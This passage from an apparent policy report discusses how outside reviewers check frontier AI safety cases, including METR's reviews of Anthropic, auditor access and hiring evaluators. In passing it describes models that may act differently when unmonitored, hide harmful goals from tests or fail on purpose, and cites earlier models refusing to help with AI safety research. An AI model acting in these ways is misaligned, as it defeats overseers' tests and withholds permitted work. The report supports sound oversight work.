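Developers are badly placed to find the defeaters in their own cases because they want to reach a particular conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the opposite goal, much as a court relies on a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

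For a safety case about cyber risks, the reviewers should include people who break into systems professionally. They may also need help from a security agency, since governments keep some methods of attack secret. If a review raises only objections that already appear in the developer's file, the reviewers probably did not search thoroughly for others.

### 4. Check that the evidence supports the step it is cited for

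An accurate test result can still be poor evidence for the claim it is meant to support. A reviewer can conclude little from a model's score on the hacking exercises without knowing how real non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but they note that study volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints.

The template also uses fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, as evidence both that the testers brought out the model's ability and that the model was not hiding it. If the examples were poor, both claims lose their support. This shared dependence is easier to see on the tree than in prose.

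Assurance 2.0 offers several ways to weigh evidence. The simplest is to take the probability the reviewer gives a claim after seeing the evidence and subtract the probability they gave it before. If a reviewer already thought the claim 90% likely and a test raises that to 92%, the test has added only two percentage points. A second piece of evidence helps most when the reviewer would not have expected it from the first. For example, monitoring criminals' chat groups and pooling reports from company security teams might catch different attacks.

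Reviewers need training in experimental design and knowledge of hacking for this. A weak review only confirms that each cited result exists.

### 5. Rerun or extend the decisive tests

A test is decisive if the opposite result would overturn the main claim. In the template, the decisive tests are the two sets of hacking exercises. The reviewer can repeat a sample of these exercises, then allow more attempts, supply better tools or add exercises the developer has never seen. Under the template's most demanding standard, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known technique would raise the score much further.

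How thoroughly a reviewer can test a safety case depends on access to the model, computing power, and engineers who have built AI agents themselves. An inexperienced team may get a low score from a capable model and mistake its own failure for the model's. Reviewers who rerun the developer's exercises with the developer's own tools and settings will probably get the same score. That rules out a clerical error but provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

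### 6. Send questions to the developer

Some doubts require answers that only the people who built the model can give. In the cyber example, the reviewer might ask how many attempts the model had at each exercise, which exercises the developer dropped and why, and who was in the apprentice group. Transcripts of near misses are also worth requesting, since a model that failed at the last step may need only a small improvement to succeed.

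The reviewer should also ask who can order the model taken offline and whether they have ever rehearsed it. A promise to take it offline within a day is partly a prediction about what executives will do when a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, which test scores can't verify.

The reviewer has to know the field well enough to recognise an evasive answer. It helps to record whether each answer rests on a document, a test or somebody's word. Weak reviewers close an issue because the developer sounded confident, or keep asking for documents without saying what would settle it.

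### 7. State the remaining doubt

To express the remaining doubt as a number, Barrett and colleagues assumed a probability for each of the three claims in the seven-day argument: 60% for detection within a day, 90% for revision of the case within five days, and 80% for shutdown within a day. The argument needs all three claims to hold. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. Allowing for doubt about the four side-claims reduces it to about 20%.

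They also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. The doubts about the three claims are 40%, 10% and 20%, for a total of 70%, which leaves a guaranteed minimum confidence of 30%. With the side-claims included, the total doubt exceeds 100% and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

An argument that needs all its steps can have a low overall probability even when every step looks strong, because the probabilities multiply. The table shows the overall probability, assuming the steps are independent.

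| Confidence in each step | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 87% |

Barrett and colleagues' example has seven parts, so 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each part. They thought that level would be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims, and their example is only a small fragment of a full safety case.

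The arithmetic may be too pessimistic. A developer that states all 20 of its assumptions gets a lower score than one that states only seven and hides the other 13, even though the first developer's case is more honest. The steps are also rarely independent, since the same team and budget may be behind several of them. Separate arguments for the same claim can also raise confidence. If either of two independent arguments would be enough and each is 80% likely to hold, the chance that at least one holds is 96%. But that gain disappears if both rely on the same test.

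A deeper problem is the source of the starting numbers, since nobody has a record of past frontier models from which to calculate how often a company shuts one down within a day. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models as forecasters, and the panel rated seven of the template's eight defeaters more likely than not to hold. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values their method produces. In a set of interviews with practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

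The numbers still help a reviewer compare doubts and see which most deserves further work. In the final report, a reviewer would do better to describe each remaining doubt in words, say how bad the consequences could be, and name the evidence that would resolve it. This takes someone who can judge probabilities without claiming more precision than the evidence allows. The conclusion of a weak review leaves out the doubts from earlier steps or replaces them with a single percentage.

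Some doubts are hard to handle even this way. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can predict novel attacks. If the reviewer doubts the monitoring, they have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has imagined yet.

### 8. Recommend a decision

The reviewer reports two separate judgements: whether the claim is probably true, and whether the safety case establishes it. These can differ because a developer can support a true claim with a poor argument. If the burden of proof is on the developer, the reviewer should return a weak case for more work even when they believe its conclusion.

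If the model in the cyber example beats the apprentice baseline once it has better tools, the inability argument fails and the developer needs a different argument, based on safeguards. If the model stays below the baseline but the baseline comes from only a handful of volunteers, the reviewer could recommend a limited release, a lower pass mark and a deadline for better evidence.

The person who writes the recommendation has to know what the regulator can legally order and be able to explain the reasons for it to officials who have no technical training. A weak review lists many serious reservations and then recommends approval without explaining why those reservations do not matter.

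### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has carried out much of this procedure on three of Anthropic's risk arguments. METR is not a regulator, and Anthropic took part voluntarily.

The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers read the unredacted report, saw Anthropic's internal review and interviewed key employees. They also had the company complete a checklist of assumptions they expected to rely on. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic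 had improved its report in response.

The next review took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March 2026, and covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team again saw the unredacted report and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. The team rated each major claim separately for the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how far the team agreed with it. METR again accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. Research has found that some recent models behave differently when they appear to be unmonitored, and METR thought Anthropic had not done enough to establish whether Opus 4.6 could tell that it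 was being tested.

METR's other main objection was to a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether modest improvements to its tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed it.

The same survey was the main evidence in a separate Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took longer, from 6 March to 27 April, and examined the survey's faults in more detail. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Staff could also read in the survey document's title and introduction that Anthropic would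 use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

METR agreed with this report's conclusion too, but judged the evidence in it inadequate. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It had also relied partly on public use in the sabotage review. A reviewer who has to decide before release would have no record of public use to consult.

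METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It did not investigate in depth whether AI research would be automated before research on weapons or hacking, because it lacked expertise in those fields. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but did not. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A regulator with legal powers would not need the company's permission to publish, but it would need at least as much expertise as METR.

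Other outside work in 2026 has mostly been testing or independent assessment. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report cites UK AISI tests, which found that earlier models often refused to help with AI safety research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This time METR built the argument itself, which avoids relying on the developer's framing but leaves the developer with less to prove.

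### How a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

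Three organisations should have caught this: BAE Systems, which wrote the case; the Ministry of Defence team that commissioned it; and QinetiQ, the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports. The procedure called for an independent review, but nobody seriously carried out the second, third or fourth step above.

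The Nimrod's fire risk was both rare and hidden, so the argument from its 30 years of flying should make AI reviewers cautious about METR's use of incident-free deployment as evidence. Incident-free deployment is reasonable evidence that a model has not automated a field of research, because people would probably notice. It is much weaker evidence against a rare or hidden failure.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers now suggest that regulators review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They are right about the history, but that does not show that the AI version would fail. A document written by people trying to prove the model dangerous would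 serve much the same purpose as the opponents Barrett and colleagues recommend.

Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive in criticizing two other departures from established practice. One is the proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards, which would make safety cases less flexible. The other is the proposal to write separate cases for separate stages, such as the initial training, when decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. Goemans and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because their template requires monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case. However, the template includes little about how the developer trained the model. If a regulator turned the template into a form, review would be quicker, but officials could approve a well-completed form without asking whether the exercises resembled a real attack.

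## Getting access to model weights, training data and internal documents

A reviewer who could only query the finished product would not get far in a merits review of the cyber template, because only the developer holds the records of its own tests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, able to see the model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour after an incident but needing the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more.

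Much of the debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argued that auditors who can only query a model miss what they could learn by examining its internals, retraining it or studying how its developer built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders often still had only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion.

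*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the simpler method, as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage has shrunk since 2024 because some recent models behave differently when they appear to be unmonitored, so a tester's queries may not show how the model behaves with customers.

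### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

A reviewer with black-box access can check whether the product on sale refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the model lacks a dangerous skill, because refusal and inability can look the same from outside. To test for the skill, they need a version with its safeguards removed, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model because it does whatever the user asks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that query limits on a public product may leave testers with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

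A model without safeguards may still score low because it has had too little training on the task. If the developer claims that extra training would not raise the model to an apprentice's level, the reviewer has to be able to fine-tune it to test the claim. The reviewer doesn't need a copy of the weights, since the developer can run the training on its own computers with examples the reviewer supplies.

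Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working through a problem. Without them, a reviewer cannot check the claim that a human or automated monitor reading the traces would notice the model planning something harmful. The traces also help a reviewer tell whether a model couldn't solve an exercise or failed on purpose. However, a model's written reasoning may not match what drove its behaviour.

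A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the values it computes while producing an answer. A reviewer may need both to check the claim that a model did not recognise that it was being tested. They could look for an internal signal that appears during tests, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are immature, and failing to find a signal is weak evidence that there is none. A regulator starting work today would probably learn more from training records and company documents than from weights.

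Training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) show how the model came to behave as it does. Without them, nobody outside the company can check whether training ever rewarded the model for getting around its overseers. The data may also show that the model had already seen the questions in a safety test, in which case it may have learned the answers rather than the behaviour being tested.

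Some claims in a safety case are about the company as well as the model. A reviewer needs internal logs to check that a model has not misbehaved while working for its own developer, and incident records to check that staff can shut it down within a day. Interviews help check the claim that the developer knows of no evidence against its safety case, because staff may know of a worrying result that nobody wrote down. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately.

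Papers use the labels for these levels of access differently. In *Expanding External Access*, "grey-box" access includes fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics* uses the same term for access to the logs and prompts of a deployed system, without any view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts fine-tuning and helpful-only models in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data, source code and company documents. A law or agreement should therefore list the items the company has to provide, because the term "grey-box access" would leave room for dispute.

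### What governments receive

The EU AI Office can compel access, but the US and British testing bodies depend on agreements with developers. The US centre, now called CAISI, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. That November it published the results of a test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had run with its British counterpart before the model's release. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cyber tasks and gave some answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

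On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

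This access is enough to measure what a model can do, and so to test an inability argument. But NIST's announcement does not mention training data, internal documents or interviews with staff, which a reviewer would need for an argument based on safeguards. The count of 40 also does not measure how thorough the work was, since a quick set of questions may count the same as weeks of work.

UK AISI also tests models before release, but under voluntary agreements that don't guarantee it access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving any organisation outside the US access to it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

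Later that month, according to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. METR, an American nonprofit, published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Opus 5.5 the same day. If Politico's report is right, a private American body could test a model before its release while an allied government's institute had to wait.

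In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express names no other model under evaluation, and Google was not part of the September dispute, so it is unclear whether the institute had received the disputed OpenAI and Anthropic models. Narayan was confident about access but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

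Britain could pass a law making access a condition of selling a model there. American developers might then have to choose between selling in Britain and following their own government's wishes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can trace a problem back through the training records instead of waiting for a finished model.

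Two earlier, shorter projects also relied on inside access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in both companies' systems that no outsider could have found through the public products.

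Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to the pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

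The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak the architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when they are necessary for a risk assessment.

The first major test of the arrangement gave mixed results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is why a second reviewer would want to see it. METR's ability to list what it had to leave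 out is valuable, but a regulator would need the unredacted report.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's risk teams | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; redactions |
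| SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
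| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce (an AI research lab) at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety case documents | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
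| Goodfire (a lab that studies the insides of models) at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

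Critics are right that OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than an employee. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI also decides much of what outsiders can investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the blog thezvi, which welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of evaluators, also concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. It notes that none of the four assessments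 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

An approved list is a serious obstacle because a worried employee may not be on it. Staff may also be reluctant to speak. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an interview is of little use if the employee is afraid to answer candidly.

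An evaluator with access to a laboratory may still not be independent of it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

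### Supervising AI developers like banks

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and the bank does not choose them or decide what they can see, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system closer to real bank supervision. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Government supervisors would receive regular reports on the companies' activities, safeguards and test results. They could also ask for internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels without first opening an investigation.

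The supervisors would have wide discretion over how to use what they learned. They might begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

For safety cases, the main advantage of standing access is that a supervisor would see evidence as the developer produced it. This would address much of the York researchers' complaint about reviewers who arrive a few weeks before launch. The supervisor would also learn about models that the developer uses internally and never releases. Because most of the evidence is digital, the supervisor would not necessarily need a permanent desk at the company, like those inspectors have at American nuclear reactors.

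Wills acknowledges that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or block useful products. They could also become too deferential to the companies, especially if those companies pay much higher salaries. Wills thinks none of these problems is bad enough to undermine the proposal. Deference could be a particular danger in AI, though, because a supervisor's most attractive future employers might be the few companies they supervise.

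Banking also shows that regulators with access to a company's internal information may still fail to act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

### Developers' objections and the replies

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 they stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR (2026) says its precautions include yearly security tests and audits, and automatic escalation of any alert left unresolved for 12 hours.

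The best way to address the risk of model theft is to have reviewers examine the weights at the developer's offices. They can run experiments on the company's machines in a secure room and leave with only their notes and agreed results. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a secure on-site environment. On-site review addresses most of the risk, and few claims in a safety case require a regulator to keep its own copy of a model.

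Trade secrets are harder to protect because the same facts can matter to both safety and competition. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a training run may help a reviewer judge a model's risks and help a rival copy the model. Anthropic limits the danger by separating the embedded METR team from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing information than to showing it to a regulator, whose staff can be legally bound to confidentiality and temporarily barred from joining a competitor.

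Developers also have legal reasons to be cautious about sharing information. In the week OpenAI announced its four agreements, California sued the company over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's notes on such incidents could become evidence in court, but that is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a regulator, whose job includes discovering such incidents. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may also lose the right to keep that advice confidential. US banking law lets banks share privileged material with their supervisors without giving up that right, and an AI law could do the same for developers.

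Secure rooms do less to protect the reviewer's secrets. A developer that can see which tests an evaluator runs on its machines could train its next model to pass them, and a government may not want to reveal a secret method of attack. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US government's testing centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

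One technique for this kind of evaluation uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the evaluator supplies encrypted test questions. Both check beforehand which program will run, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed to release. The evaluator can therefore test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

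Enclaves work well for fixed tests with well-defined results. They are much less useful for following up a suspicious transcript, because the reviewer cannot know in advance which records they will need. They also don't get employees to talk freely or companies to hand over embarrassing memos. That requires legal protection for employees and credible penalties for companies.

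## Hiring and keeping qualified reviewers

A regulator with full access to a developer's checkpoints, training records and internal memos would still need people who could interpret them. Few people can, and the companies under review also want to hire them.

### The experts a merits review needs

Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. A biologist has to judge whether the tests cover the difficult laboratory steps. A machine-learning researcher has to establish whether the testers brought out everything the model can do, while a security specialist tries to break the safeguards. An assurance engineer, who checks safety arguments in industries such as nuclear power, looks for claims that the evidence doesn't support. A lawyer works out what the regulator can demand and whether its decision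 would survive an appeal.

Some posts combine two of these backgrounds. NIST has advertised for someone to design and run national-security tests of AI models built for biology, and in August 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a specialist in the same kind of model under the title *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. A month later, the institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertised for people to attack models' safeguards and look for weaknesses. The team wanted candidates with hands-on research experience with large language models and publications at leading conferences, who could also apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

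Both institutes have specialists in machine learning, cyber security, biology and chemistry. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six small teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. No team specialises in law or assurance engineering. The legal gap is easier to fill because the centre belongs to a government department with its own lawyers.

The lack of assurance engineers could matter more than the lack of machine-learning researchers. Safety engineers were the ones who criticised UK AISI's cyber safety case template for leaving out reasoning. People with that training are probably also easier to recruit, since AI developers don't yet compete for them as hard.

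### How many people the institutes have

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably includes only the technical staff, in which case the total is higher.

NIST's careers page doesn't list a headcount for CAISSI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, apparently counting everyone at both institutes. If UK AISI had 100 staff, CAISSI had at most 33. If UK AISI had 150, including policy and operations staff, CAISSI could have had nearly 50. Either figure would make the US centre about as small as the EU AI Office's safety unit.

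Even 100 technical staff would have limited time to review safety cases, because they have other work. UK AISI lists seven research areas, including cyber misuse, alignment and the influence of AI on people's views, so an even split would put about 14 people in each. Staff also invent new attacks, build software tools and write papers. If several developers submitted safety cases in the same month, the institute would have to interrupt some of that research or review the cases less thoroughly.

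### The pay gap

UK AISI pays well by public-sector standards. Its red-team posts are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and technical jobs, and they come with a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary base salary. At the highest advertised level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for £145,000 in total. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, into a pension, which brings the total to roughly £166,600.

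The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered far less for a post in a government-backed AI security research programme. CAISI's top pay is close to UK AISI's, judging by NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026).

| Post | Advertised pay per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The Alan Turing Institute, Offensive Security Unit | £45,505–£51,465 | June 2026 |
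| UK AISI, lowest advertised level | £65,000–£75,000 | September 2026 |
| UK AISI, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 | September 2026 |
| UK AISI, highest advertised level | £145,000 (about $195,000) | September 2026 |
| CAISSI, Frontier Assessment team | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |

Developers' pay is harder to establish. The New York Times reported that many UK AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but it gave no individual figures and did not separate salary from shares. "Multimillion" implies at least $2 million, which is about ten times the institute's top advertised salary of $195,000, or about nine times if the institute's pension contribution is included.

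The ratio without equity depends on a guess about how much of the package is salary. If salary is a quarter of the package, or $500,000, a senior researcher would earn about 2.6 times as much in salary at a developer. If it is half, they would earn about five times as much. These estimates are for people with exceptional offers, and the gap for an average engineer is probably smaller.

A government could close the salary gap. Raising the salaries of 100 senior researchers from $195,000 to $500,000 would cost about $30 million a year, roughly a third of UK AISI's annual budget. Raising them to the full $2 million would cost about $180 million a year, or twice that budget.

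Cash pay also can't offer the chance of a much larger gain that shares do. Anthropic's valuation was about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from the start of 2023 would have grown to about $22 million, before allowing for any new shares issued since.

### Why people join anyway

UK AISI offers researchers access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. They can publish their work and brief the officials who make policy. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and now co-leads its misuse red team.

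Some of the staff who gave up larger pay packages described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wants CAISI to recruit the same way. He told Congress in July 2026 that evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector and that attracting them would take more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

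Short appointments suit a field in which technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and researchers can more easily give up higher pay for two years than for a whole career. But they work poorly for safety cases that developers revise every few months, because a reviewer who leaves after two years may be the person who knows what the company promised in earlier versions and which doubts it never resolved. A regulator would need some permanent staff to keep that knowledge, and assurance engineers and lawyers may be better suited to those posts than machine-learning researchers.

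UK AISI can recruit more widely than its American counterpart, CAISI. It considers applicants of any nationality, although it prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and it also takes people on secondment from other organisations. CAISI requires US citizenship, which excludes the many foreign researchers in American AI laboratories, and generally expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

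CAISSI can use direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint qualified applicants without ranking them all or giving preference to military veterans. In its notice for the Frontier Assessment post, NIST justified this by citing a "severe shortage of candidates", and allowed the appointment to run for up to four years without another competition. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. However, by 30 September 2026 all six of the centre's teams had stopped hiring.

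### CAISSI's lost leaders

Neither institute appears to publish its staff turnover rate, but CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed his removal to the dispute.

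His successor, Chris Fall, was a neuroscientist by training who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, and officials did not explain why. Fall was the third head of AI testing the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily while keeping that job. The Commerce Department said in July that it could name a permanent director within weeks, but AP reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant.

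CAISSI has lost other staff, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which doesn't say how many. Burns's removal may also deter people at the leading laboratories from applying, since it showed that a former employer's quarrel with the government could end a career at CAISSI within days. New hires may face a one-year trial period, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

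In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, which gives researchers another reason to work elsewhere. A scientist who spends two years on secret reports may have little to show the next employer. UK AISI still advertises the chance to publish as a benefit.

The US government has recruited engineers quickly for other work. On 25 November the White House announced that the US Tech Force, a programme run by the government's personnel office, had hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. That is many times the likely size of CAISSI's staff. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* describes their job as securing government systems. Engineers will therefore join the government, but it is unclear how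 many of these hires could evaluate a frontier model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its workforce and is now trying to replace it. By September, about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance. Representative James Walkinshaw warned that former staff would be hard to win back after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out. CAISI could face the same difficulties if Congress gave it more money, because it would be recruiting from a smaller group of people with better offers elsewhere.

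### Reviewers who come from the developers

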